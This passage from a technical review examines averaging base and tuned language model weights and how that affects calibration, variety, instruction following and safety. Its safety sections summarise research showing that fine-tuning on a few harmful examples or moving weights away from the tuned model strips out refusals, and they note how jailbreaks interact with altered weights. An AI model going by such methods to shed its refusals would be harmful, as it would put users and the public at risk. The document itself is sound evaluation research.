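Other methods keep the two models separate and alternate between them. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) introduces BACo, which uses a set of rules to choose which model generates the next token. The tuned model always generates the first token and determines when the response ends. This avoids the question of whether averaged weights will work, but both models have to be running. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) removes that need by training a tuned model on text produced by BACo, with special tokens around the passages from the base model. With this training, Llama-3.1-8B's responses were about 48% more varied in meaning than those of the original tuned model.

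*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the base model further on creative writing, then adds s · (θ_tuned − θ_base) to its weights, where s sets how much of the original tuning to put back. Without the extra training, this would be ordinary interpolation with λ = s. The method then uses reinforcement learning to encourage variety, so its results don't isolate the effect of the weight arithmetic.

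### Predicting how people answer

Variety is not enough for simulating a population, because the frequencies have to be right as well. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, test this with 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests. (Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier worked on both this paper and the calibration study.) The model receives a description of a group and has to predict what share of it chose each option. The score is based on

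S = 100 · (1 − distance(people, model) / distance(people, uniform))

where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, and "uniform" means an equal share for every option. If people split 70% to 30% and the model predicts 60% to 40%, its distance is 0.1. An equal split has a distance of 0.2, so the model scores 50. A model that gives the majority answer 100% has a distance of 0.3 and scores −50, even though it named the right majority. (The benchmark divides by the average distance over each dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people really do split evenly.)

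Hu and colleagues report that the best mixture scored 20.4, higher than both the base model (7.7) and the tuned model (18.2). These scores appear to be for Gemma-3-12B, whose base and tuned versions score 7.7 and 18.6 in SimBench's own results. A score of 20.4 is still low, because the mixture's error was only about a fifth smaller than that of predicting an equal split among the answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary tuned model of similar size, scored 20.8.

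#### Why the base model did worst

The base model came last, which is surprising because pretraining teaches a model how often people say things. It does come first on some questions. Hu, Baumann and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. Where people nearly all agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and beyond about 80% of the maximum possible disagreement, tuning lowered the score. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of high- and low-disagreement questions.

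A further analysis divided the effect of tuning into two parts. Tuning lowered the score by 1.74 points by making predictions less spread out, and raised it by 6.46 points in other ways, probably in part because tuned models are better at following instructions to answer as a particular group would. Ideally, averaging would remove the 1.74-point loss and keep the 6.46-point gain. The best mixture scored 2.2 points higher than the tuned model, which is close to the 1.74 points this would recover, but the analysis covers many models and can't confirm the explanation for a single one.

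The two kinds of model also answered in different ways. Hu, Baumann and colleagues read base models' probabilities for the option letters directly, but asked tuned models to write a percentage for each option. They did this because the tuned models' option probabilities gave far worse results, often with scores well below zero. The gap between 7.7 and 18.2 therefore compares a base model's option probabilities with a tuned model's written estimates. The calibration paper's description of the test doesn't specify which method it used for mixtures. If the mixtures wrote percentages, averaging improved the model's estimates. If the test used option probabilities, averaging restored the spread in the model's own answers.

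Tuning generally helped models with more than about 10 billion parameters and often hurt smaller ones. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 8.8 to −12.0 after tuning, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B fell from 2.6 to −21.4. The mixture result comes from a model that tuning had helped, and it's unclear whether averaging would help models that tuning hurt as much.

#### Tuning as a gain and a loss

Hu, Baumann and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining minimizes KL(data ‖ model), which heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything people say. RLHF in effect minimizes KL(model ‖ target), which penalizes a model less for settling on one good answer. If people split evenly and a model gives one side 99%, the first measure is 1.61 and the second is 0.64. The direction can't fully explain the narrowing, because both measures are zero when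 the model matches its target exactly. The RLHF target is itself narrow when β is small, as explained in the first section.

But tuning also more than doubled Gemma's SimBench score, and returning to the base model would have removed that gain along with the overconfidence. The kind of tuning matters too. Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.2 as a base model, 16.6 after general instruction tuning, and 8.5 after researchers trained it on a large collection of psychology experiments to produce Centaur. The training on experiments improved predictions while preserving the base model's ability to represent disagreement, whereas general tuning helped mainly where people agreed.

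In SimBench, a model predicts the whole distribution of answers at once. Researchers can also simulate people one at a time and count the answers, which Grief-Albert and colleagues call emulation. They set up each exchange with a base model as an interview, let the model answer in free text, and had another language model match each response to a survey option. Base models did better than tuned ones in this setting, as described in the first section, so averaging has the most to recover there. No published work appears to have tested averaged models this way.

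Forecasting real events seems to be another gap. A well-calibrated mixture might give better probabilities for elections or product launches, but recent work improves forecasts by other means. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions whose outcomes have since become known, and its forecasts beat those of a Qwen model seven times as large. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the forecasting model unchanged and trains a small add-on to correct its probabilities, using both real outcomes and the forecasts of human crowds. Both methods learn from real outcomes, which averaging does not use.

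## What instruction following and safety lose

Moving the weights back towards the base model restores calibration and variety, but it can weaken instruction following and safety, because the base model follows instructions poorly and was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Hu and colleagues measured both losses and put most of the results in appendix tables. The losses differ greatly between model families, and some are large even when the base model makes up only a tenth of the average.

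### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval (Instruction-Following Evaluation) tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. A prompt might ask for at least 400 words, three uses of the word "AI", or a particular closing phrase. The program checks for these features but not for the quality of the response.

IFEval has 541 prompts, many with more than one instruction. Nearly all of Hu and colleagues' scores correspond to a whole number of prompts, which suggests that a response counted only if it obeyed every instruction in its prompt. The Llama scores for DARE-TIES do not, so they probably come from a different measure. That may be why DARE-TIES seemed to do so much better than SLERP on Llama at low values of λ.

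The SLERP mixtures scored as follows on IFEval:

| Model | Base (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 | Tuned (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.9 | 35.5 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.4 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.3 | 51.9 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.7 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.9 | 39.4 | 45.3 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
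| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 51.4 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 23.7 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 73.0 |

No mixture in any of the seven pairs matched its tuned parent, whichever merging rule Hu and colleagues used. Mixing in a one-tenth share of the base model (λ = 0.9) lowered scores by 3 points or less in the two larger Gemma models, but by 15 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 34 in Llama, which is more than half of what tuning had added. The Llama mixture that lost those 34 points also recovered almost all of the model's lost calibration.

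For Llama, randomly sending nine in ten requests to the tuned model and the rest to the base model would give an IFEval score of about 66%, compared with 39% for the averaged model. Averaging beat this kind of random choice for Gemma-3-27B at λ = 0.8, scoring 75.6% compared with 68.5%, but fell 15 points short of it for Gemma-3-4B at λ = 0.7.

A difference in testing may explain part of Llama's drop on IFEval, as with its sudden rise in ECE. For example, if the mixtures lacked the tuned model's signal to stop writing, they could produce a required closing phrase and then continue, which would fail the prompt. Large losses aren't inevitable, since Wu and colleagues' mixture of Qwen3's Thinking and base models did almost as well on IFEval as their mixtures of two tuned models.

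#### The price of the best exam score

The mixture with the highest accuracy on MMLU-Pro is usually a poor choice for following instructions. For each pair, the next table shows the difference in percentage points between the best SLERP mixture for MMLU-Pro and the tuned model on both tests.

| Model | λ of the mixture | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 | +0.8 | −40.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.4 | +4.4 | −36.4 |
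| Gemma-3-27B | 0.5 | +4.1 | −28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.8 | +1.3 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.9 | +5.0 | −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 | +2.8 | −15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The tuned Gemma-3-27B followed all the instructions in 436 of the 541 prompts. The equal mixture did so in 281, about a third fewer. This drop may not matter to someone who uses the model only to sort messages into categories, but anyone chatting with it would notice.

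Hu and colleagues say that some mixtures "Pareto-dominate" the tuned model, meaning that they are better on one measure and no worse on the others. This is true for multiple-choice accuracy and calibration, but not for any mixture they built once IFEval is included. They also suggest λ = 0.5 as a simple default that works well across benchmarks, but it lowers IFEval scores by between 16 and 49 points.

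In the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, the tradeoff is much better when the averaged weights stay close to the tuned ones. At λ = 0.9, the model gained 2 points on MMLU-Pro and recovered some of its calibration, but lost 3 points on IFEval.

### Hard mathematics

On MATH Level 5, the models saw four solved examples and had to produce the exact answer. Tuning raised the share of problems solved from 25% to 63% for Gemma-3-27B and from 23% to 49% for Qwen2.5-7B.

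At λ = 0.9, which gives the base model a one-tenth share of the average, the three Gemma models in the table lost less than a point each, and Gemma-3-27B lost nothing. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49.0% to 35.8%, losing half of what tuning had added. Qwen2.5-3B lost 57% of its gain and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 89%. Increasing the base model's share further did less additional damage, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 35.5% at λ = 0.8 and 32.3% at λ = 0.7.

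The larger Gemma models can be averaged with a small share of their base model's weights without losing much on IFEval or MATH, but Qwen2.5 can't, unless a difference in testing also lowered its scores.

### Scores that rise and fall along the line

The linear mixtures of Qwen2.5-7B gave the strangest results in these tables. As noted earlier, some of the gaps between linear averaging and SLERP may be due to a fault, which the MATH scores help to locate.

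| Measure | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, linear | 50.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 56.9 |
| IFEval, SLERP | 51.4 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| IFEval, DARE-TIES | 51.4 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| MATH Level 5, linear | 29.0 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 33.5 | 34.6 |

The linear scores on IFEval drop by 17 points between λ = 0.5 and 0.6 and rise by 20 between 0.8 and 0.9. They are also far too low at λ = 0.2 (23.1%, compared with 35.5% for SLERP) and λ = 0.4 (27.0%, compared with 44.9%). With 541 prompts, the standard error of a score is about 2 points, so sampling noise doesn't explain any of these gaps.

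On MATH, the same linear mixtures improved steadily with λ and stayed close to the SLERP mixtures. MATH also requires the model to write its answers, so badly merged weights should have lowered those scores too. The problem is therefore probably in the IFEval runs, perhaps in how the prompts were formatted or where generation stopped.

Someone who had tested only the linear mixtures at 0.5 and 0.8 would have concluded that adding more of the tuned model makes instruction following worse. A single run at one value of λ can't rule out this kind of mistake. Neighbouring values of λ should give similar scores, so a score far from its neighbours needs a second run before anyone relies on it.

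### Two safety tests and what they measure

Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests, ToxiGen and WMDP, on mixtures of Gemma-3-12B and of Qwen2.5-7B. A higher score is better on ToxiGen but worse on WMDP.

| λ | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
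| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Most of the loss on ToxiGen comes in the first step away from the tuned model. At λ = 0.9, Gemma lost 28 of the 43 points that tuning had added, and Qwen lost slightly more than its whole gain. The same Gemma mixture lost less than a point on each of IFEval and MATH, so a developer who checked only those two tests would have missed the drop in ToxiGen.

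#### Recognizing hateful text or avoiding it

ToxiGen is a dataset, not a single test, so the meaning of this drop depends on how Hu and colleagues used it. It contains more than 270,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups, some toxic and some harmless. According to *ToxiGen* (2022), almost all are implicit, so a list of slurs would not catch the toxic ones.

Researchers use the dataset in two ways. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) tests whether a model recognizes hateful text by scoring how accurately it picks the option that says whether a statement is hateful. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) tests whether a model writes toxic text by having it write a continuation, which a separate classifier then judges.

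Hu and colleagues label their test "generative toxicity", which suggests the second use. But they say they ran all their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard testing program whose ToxiGen task is the first use. The task prompts the model to judge whether a statement is hateful and compares its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

The scores fit the recognition test better. Gemma's score was 43.2% for the base model and for the mixtures at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 43.3% at 0.4 and 0.5. Four models writing their own text would be unlikely to produce toxic passages at exactly the same rate. They would get the same score if they gave every statement the same answer and that answer was right 43.2% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%.

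This also suggests why the score drops so sharply. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score for "hateful" is above zero, and that it gives hateful statements +1 and harmless ones −1, so every answer is right. If averaging adds 1.5 to both scores, they become +2.5 and +0.5, and the model labels everything hateful. It still scores hateful statements 2 points higher than harmless ones, but its accuracy has dropped to the share of statements that are hateful. A small shift in the model's general preference for "yes" or "no" could therefore look like a total loss of the skill. Measuring accuracy separately for the two kinds of statement would reveal such a shift, though the two accuracies can differ widely even in ordinary tuned models. *Eureka* (2024) found that several leading models, including Claude models and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were often more than 40 points less accurate on toxic statements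 than on neutral ones.

If Hu and colleagues did run the recognition test, their conclusion that toxicity increases towards the base model doesn't follow. The result would mean that the mixtures became worse at judging other people's text, which matters for content moderation, but not necessarily that they wrote more hateful text.

#### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers could help someone cause serious harm. A higher score means the model contains more of this information.

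Hu and colleagues describe the scores as relatively flat, and the changes are small. But every Gemma mixture scored higher than both the base and tuned models, beating the tuned model by up to 2.4 points. Qwen's mixtures reached 62.5%, which is 4.1 points above the tuned model and 1.7 above the base. These gains probably come from the same effect that raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, since a mixture that answers more science questions correctly is likely to answer more dangerous ones correctly too.

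Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is the safeguard that a return towards the base model seems most likely to weaken. A model can know the answer to every WMDP question and decline to give it, or recognize hateful statements perfectly and still write one on request.

### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that their mixtures don't add to the risks the public already faces. Anyone can download the base model, so they call it the "Safety Floor" and say that any mixture of it with the tuned model is "inherently at least as safe". They also urge thorough safety testing before a mixture is deployed.

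The paper's figures don't support the word "inherently". All nine Qwen mixtures scored below the base on ToxiGen, by 1 to 2.5 points, and six of the nine scored above it on WMDP. These differences are small and may not matter in practice. Still, some mixtures beat both parent models on MMLU-Pro, so there is no reason to assume a mixture must score between its parents on safety measures.

A bigger weakness is that the argument leaves out usefulness. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, but it is also hard for someone with bad intentions to use. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) rated 73% of the responses from the base model Falcon3-7B-Base as unsafe, but much of that output was degenerate text rather than compliance. A mixture could follow requests far better. The Gemma-3-12B mixture at λ = 0.9 followed instructions almost as well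 as the tuned model and scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge. It would be more dangerous than either parent if it had also lost some of its refusals, but nobody has reported whether it had.

A better argument that averaging adds little risk is that a malicious user with the weights can already remove a model's refusals in other ways. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat version of LLaMA2-7B on ten harmful examples. The model failed to refuse 0.2% of 520 harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 85.2% afterwards.

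This reasoning applies to deliberate misuse of open models, but not to a company that replaces its tuned model with a mixture to get better calibration. The company's customers were using the tuned model before, so the mixture should be compared with that model, and it is far worse on ToxiGen. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a developer that averages in a checkpoint it has never released, because it assumes the public already has access to that checkpoint.

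### Refusals on the way from base to tuned

Peng and colleagues measured refusals in models made by mixing the weights of LLaMA2-7B and its chat version in different proportions. They gave each model the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain phrases.

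As expected, the base model was much less safe than the chat model. With the chat model's template, however, mixtures close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model. At least for LLaMA2, mixing in a little of the base model did not weaken refusals. This contrasts with the sudden fall on ToxiGen, though both the models and the tests differ.

They then moved the weights of four chat models, including versions of LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, in random directions. Each model stayed safe up to a certain distance, then almost immediately stopped refusing harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call the stable region a "safety basin". General ability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. Beyond the basin, the models still wrote fluently but complied with harmful requests, a combination the safety-floor argument does not account for. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based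 Sample Selection* (2026) concludes from this that one large change to the weights can push a model out of the basin when many small ones might not.

The width of the basin in random directions is a poor guide to how far one can move towards the base model. Peng and colleagues found that models broke down completely once a random change exceeded about half the size of the weights. A base model usually differs from its tuned version by much less than that, yet it doesn't refuse, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

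*AsFT* (2025) compared an alignment direction, obtained by subtracting an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's, with a harmful direction, obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. Models stayed safe over a much wider range along the alignment direction than along the harmful one. This is encouraging because averaging a tuned model with its base moves the weights along an alignment direction. But the safe range must end somewhere before the base model, and that point has to be measured for each pair of models.

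#### How automatic scoring can mislead

Base models are hard to score automatically. When given the chat template, the LLaMA2 base model repeated the template's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the scoring program mistook phrases in it for refusals of some harmful requests. Falcon's degenerate text caused the opposite error, making a base model look more willing to help than it was. Mixtures with a large share of the base model could be misjudged in either way.

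The system prompt also affects how well refusals survive changes to the weights. Peng and colleagues measured this by averaging a model's safety over many nearby sets of weights, where a score of 100 means that every version refused everything. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 scored 74 with its default system prompt and 21 with none. A mixture that passes a safety test with one system prompt could therefore fail with another.

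Testing a mixture with old jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, can make it look safer than it is. Some small random changes to LLaMA2's weights made it much more resistant to jailbreaks that worked on the original. Attackers had fitted those prompts to the original weights. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could design new prompts that work on the altered models too.

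### Refusals in other merged models

Most research on safety and merging combines several fine-tuned models instead of averaging one with its base model. It still helps explain how a merged model can keep one safety skill and lose another.

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes an experiment with two fine-tuned versions of the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B. The first learned to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, and the second learned to refuse harmful ones. Merging them by linear averaging, SLERP, TIES or DARE-TIES gave models that refused but could no longer classify well. In each layer, the changes from refusal training were four to five times as large as those from classification training, so they dominated the merge.

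The opposite could happen in a mixture with the base model, depending on which skill relies on larger or more robust changes. The experiment shows that averaging can affect a model's ability to recognize harm differently from its tendency to refuse to cause it. The drop in Gemma's and Qwen's ToxiGen scores is therefore weak evidence about how their refusals changed.

*Asymmetric Collapse* cites Hammoud and colleagues (2024), who found that adding one misaligned model to a merge of aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. A base model isn't misaligned in the same sense, since nobody has trained it to be harmful, but it adds no refusal training to the merge.

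A refusal rate is also incomplete without a count of refusals that the model shouldn't have made. *SLIM* (2026) tests merged models on 749 harmful prompts and 940 harmless ones, almost half of which are worded to look suspicious. It combines the results into a balanced score:

balanced score = (harmful prompts refused + 100 − harmless prompts refused) / 2

where both refusal figures are percentages. A model that refuses everything scores 50, the same as one that refuses nothing. One that refuses 80% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 85.

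The paper's own merging method produced a Gemma model that refused 58.6% of the harmful prompts and a Llama model that refused 75.6%. The Llama merge had the best average over five kinds of test among the 11 methods compared, but ranked third without the safety tests because it had traded some quality in other languages for safety. A single average can hide this trade-off, just as an MMLU-Pro score doesn't show what a mixture loses on IFEval.

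*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that standard merging methods failed to resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Averaging with the base model might help a tuned model that is too cautious, as LLaMA2's chat version tends to be. But a mixture that answers more harmless requests may also answer more harmful ones, and Hu and colleagues' tests include neither kind.

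## Choosing the mixing coefficient and testing the result

A mixture can do well on one test and badly on another, so picking the λ with the highest score on a single test is risky. It's safer to decide first how much instruction following and safety the model may lose, and then look for the mixture that recovers the most of what alignment training removed within those limits. Building another mixture takes little compute, so most of the effort goes into testing.

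### A procedure

1. Set the limits before testing any mixtures. They should cover instruction following, refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones. Measure the tuned model first, because a limit that suits one model may be out of reach for another. A minimum of 75% on IFEval would rule out even the tuned Gemma-3-4B, which scores 70.4%.
2. Test λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using the two ends to check the merging and the testing.
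3. Test more values around the point where mixtures start to meet the limits. When the earlier model is a base model, that point is usually close to the tuned end, so 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 are good values to try.
4. Among the mixtures that meet every limit, choose the one that recovers the most on one set of tasks. Then check it on tasks that played no part in the choice.
5. Repeat the tests on the chosen mixture and its neighbours to see how much the scores vary.

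The fourth step guards against choosing a mixture that scored well by chance. If nine mixtures are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. When the mixtures are tested on the same questions, their errors are partly shared and the bias is smaller, but only testing on fresh tasks removes it.

Repeated runs on the same prompts measure only the randomness of sampling. A model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answers every time, but its score would still change with a new set of prompts. When comparing two mixtures on the same prompts, it helps to count only the prompts that one passes and the other fails. If mixture A alone passes 30 prompts and mixture B alone passes 20, A leads by 10 with a standard error of √50, or about 7. That lead is too small to be confident that A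 is better.

Sometimes no mixture meets the limits. Hu and colleagues tested 63 SLERP mixtures across their seven main model pairs. If a developer accepts a loss of up to 5 points on IFEval, only three qualify: Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.9, and Gemma-3-27B at 0.8 and 0.9. For the other five pairs, the developer would have to keep the tuned model or try values between 0.9 and 1, for which nobody has reported results.

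### A worked example with Gemma-3-27B

Suppose that a developer wants the best-calibrated mixture of Gemma-3-27B that scores above 75% on IFEval. The published SLERP results near the tuned end are:

| λ | IFEval (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0.219 |
| 0.6 | 52.3 | 51.1 | 0.254 |
| 0.7 | 64.0 | 51.0 | 0.284 |
| 0.8 | 75.6 | 50.6 | 0.312 |
| 0.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 0.341 |
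| 1 (tuned) | 80.6 | 47.8 | 0.478 |

The equal mixture has the highest accuracy on MMLU-Pro but misses the IFEval limit by 23 points. The lowest λ that meets the limit is 0.8. That mixture keeps about two-thirds of the equal mixture's gain in accuracy over the tuned model, and its ECE is about a third lower than the tuned model's. There is little point in testing 0.75, which would probably score around 70% on IFEval.

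The tests that were not used to choose λ can confirm the choice. At λ = 0.8, accuracy on BBH was 67.6%, compared with 67.2% for the tuned model, and ECE was 0.209 instead of 0.302. On GPQA, accuracy was 37.8% instead of 36.2%, and ECE was 0.403 instead of 0.590. The score on MATH Level 5 was a point lower. The better calibration therefore carries over to other tasks, with little loss in the other scores.

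The mixture narrowly passed IFEval, with 409 of 541 prompts correct, three more than it needed. The other two merging rules give a rough idea of the noise, since they should produce nearly the same model. At λ = 0.8, linear averaging scored 77.6% and DARE-TIES 76.9%, so all three rules passed. But to be 95% sure that a mixture would stay above 75% on new prompts of the same kind, a developer would need a score of about 78%, which none of the SLERP mixtures reached. Testing 0.85 and 0.9 on more prompts would be a sensible next step.

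This check can't show that the mixture is safe, because there are no published safety results for mixtures of Gemma-3-27B. The smaller Gemma-3-12B lost 28 points on ToxiGen at the same λ, and neither model has results for refusals. The mixture at λ = 0.8 has met only the instruction-following limit, so it isn't ready for public use.

### Why the published defaults differ

Papers recommend very different values of λ, partly because they start from different earlier models and partly because they try to protect different things.

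| Work | Earlier model | Later model | λ | What it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues (WiSE-FT) | CLIP before fine-tuning | CLIP after fine-tuning | 0.5 | Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures |
| Hu and colleagues | Base model | Tuned model | 0.5 | Multiple-choice accuracy and calibration |
| Lin and colleagues | SFT model | RLHF model | 0.2 | Reading, translation and reward |
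| Ratzlaff and colleagues | Original Mistral | Mistral trained on images | 0.9 | Text skills and visual skills |

An equal average makes the most sense when both models can already do the task. Suppose that their errors are unrelated, with variances v_earlier and v_later. The variance of the averaged error is

(1 − λ)² · v_earlier + λ² · v_later

and it is smallest at

λ = v_earlier / (v_earlier + v_later)

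The best λ is 0.5 if the variances are equal and 0.8 if the earlier model's variance is four times as large. CLIP could classify pictures before fine-tuning, and Gemma's base models answer exam questions about as well as its tuned models, so 0.5 is a reasonable first guess for both. That guess isn't reasonable for instruction following, because the base model does it badly.

Lin and colleagues could go as low as 0.2 because their earlier model was an SFT model that had already learned to follow instructions, although Hu and colleagues describe it as pretrained. Using 0.2 with a base model gives a very different result, with Gemma-3-27B scoring only 30.7% on IFEval. Lin and colleagues' figure is also in some doubt, as explained earlier, so 0.8 is worth testing as well.

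Even for a single pair of models, the best mixing coefficient depends on the test. Gemma-3-27B's SLERP mixtures did best at 0.8 on BBH, 0.7 on GPQA and 0.5 on MMLU-Pro. A default value is therefore useful only as a starting point for a sweep.

### Behaviour that changes in stages

Testing only a few mixing coefficients is risky because the mixture's behaviour may change abruptly between them. Wu and colleagues found such changes when they mixed the 4-billion-parameter Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3. The Thinking model writes a marker to separate its reasoning from the answer. The table shows how the mixture's behaviour changed as the Thinking model's share rose.

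| λ | IFEval (%) | Tokens per IFEval response | IFEval responses with the marker (%) | AIME'25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 83.5 | 1,174 | 0 | 46.6 |
| 0.2 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 0 | 52.2 |
| 0.4 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 2 | 55.8 |
| 0.5 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 70 | 62.5 |
| 0.6 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 100 | 71.0 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 100 | 80.5 |
| 1 (Thinking) | 86.6 | 2,091 | 100 | 80.4 |

Wu and colleagues divide the changes into three stages:

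- Below λ = 0.4, the mixture's IFEval responses get longer but almost never contain the marker. On AIME'25, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rises from 76.7% to 90.0%, while the average score rises by only 9 points.
- Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from rare to universal. The average AIME'25 score rises by another 15 points, but the share solved at least once stays at 90.0%. The mixture solves the same number of problems more reliably.
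- Above 0.6, responses to AIME'25 problems grow from about 12,700 tokens to 22,800. The score improves until about 0.8 and then levels off, so the pure Thinking model uses 30% more tokens than the mixture at 0.8 for the same result.

At λ = 0.6, the mixture did nearly as well on IFEval as the Thinking model. At 0.5, it scored 15 points lower than the Instruct model and 18 points lower than the Thinking model. Someone who tested only 0, 0.5 and 1 would miss the better result and conclude that these models can't be averaged without losing instruction following.

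Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to long responses, since some IFEval prompts limit length, but one of their examples suggests another cause. When a prompt asked for one of three short phrases and nothing else, the mixture at 0.4 reasoned at length, as the Thinking model does, and then chose a phrase, but it separated the reasoning from the answer with a marker meant for calling an outside tool. A program that looked for the usual marker would count the response as having no explicit reasoning, treat the whole text as the answer, and fail it. If this happened often, the mixtures were already reasoning before the second stage, and the main change at 0.5 was that they began to write the right marker. The responses at λ = 0.4 fit this explanation, since they ran to 6,492 tokens and almost none had the usual marker.

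A smooth change in the weights can produce a jump like this by changing the probability of one crucial token. Suppose that averaging the weights acts like averaging the models' scores, and that, to use invented numbers, the right marker scores 25 points below its main rival in the Instruct model and 25 points above it in the Thinking model. The difference is then −5 at λ = 0.4, 0 at 0.5 and +5 at 0.6, so the probability of writing the right marker rises from 0.7% to 50% to 99.3%.

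The transition came later in the 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, from 0.5 to 0.8. In a mixture of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, it ran from 0.4 to 0.8. All of these pairs combine two tuned models, so a mixture of a base model and its tuned version may behave differently. However, Gemma-3-27B's IFEval score also stayed flat from 0.5 to 0.6, then rose by 23 points over the next two steps.

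Recording response length and the share of responses that end properly takes almost no extra work and would reveal many such changes. Adjusting the sampling settings is unlikely to fix them. Wu and colleagues tried 12 combinations of temperature and top-p (a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens) on the mixture with a coefficient of 0.4, and its IFEval score stayed between 69.7% and 71.3%.

### Going past the tuned model

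The interpolation formula also allows λ greater than 1. At λ = 1.2, a weight that tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.32. This is called extrapolation, and it exaggerates the effect of tuning.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, report that it can improve a model. Their method, ExPO, starts from an SFT model and continues past the version trained on preferences:

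θ = θ_tuned + α · (θ_tuned − θ_SFT)

Setting λ = 1 + α in the usual formula extrapolates past the fine-tuned weights. This was tested on twelve publicly available models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, with α chosen between 0.1 and 0.5 using a reward model's scores on separate prompts. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, which GPT-4 judges. The win rate rose by up to 10.1 percentage points, or by up to 4.5 after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. For seven of the models, the best α was 0.5, the largest value tried, so a larger α might have helped them more.

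Changes in other skills were mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one model's score rose from 11.4% to 27.3% and another's fell from 67.3% to 59.6%. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

Hu and colleagues got the opposite result when they extrapolated from the base version of Gemma-3-12B past its tuned version. The IFEval score fell only slightly at λ = 1.1, from 77.1% to 75.4%, but was down to 58.8% at λ = 1.5. ECE on MMLU-Pro also worsened, from 0.533 to 0.608 at λ = 1.5.

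#### Does the length of the step explain the difference?

Post-training as a whole usually changes a model more than preference training alone, so an extra half of the distance from base to tuned model may be a much longer step than an extra half of the distance from SFT to DPO. Neither paper reports these distances, but another experiment by Zheng and colleagues allows an indirect test.

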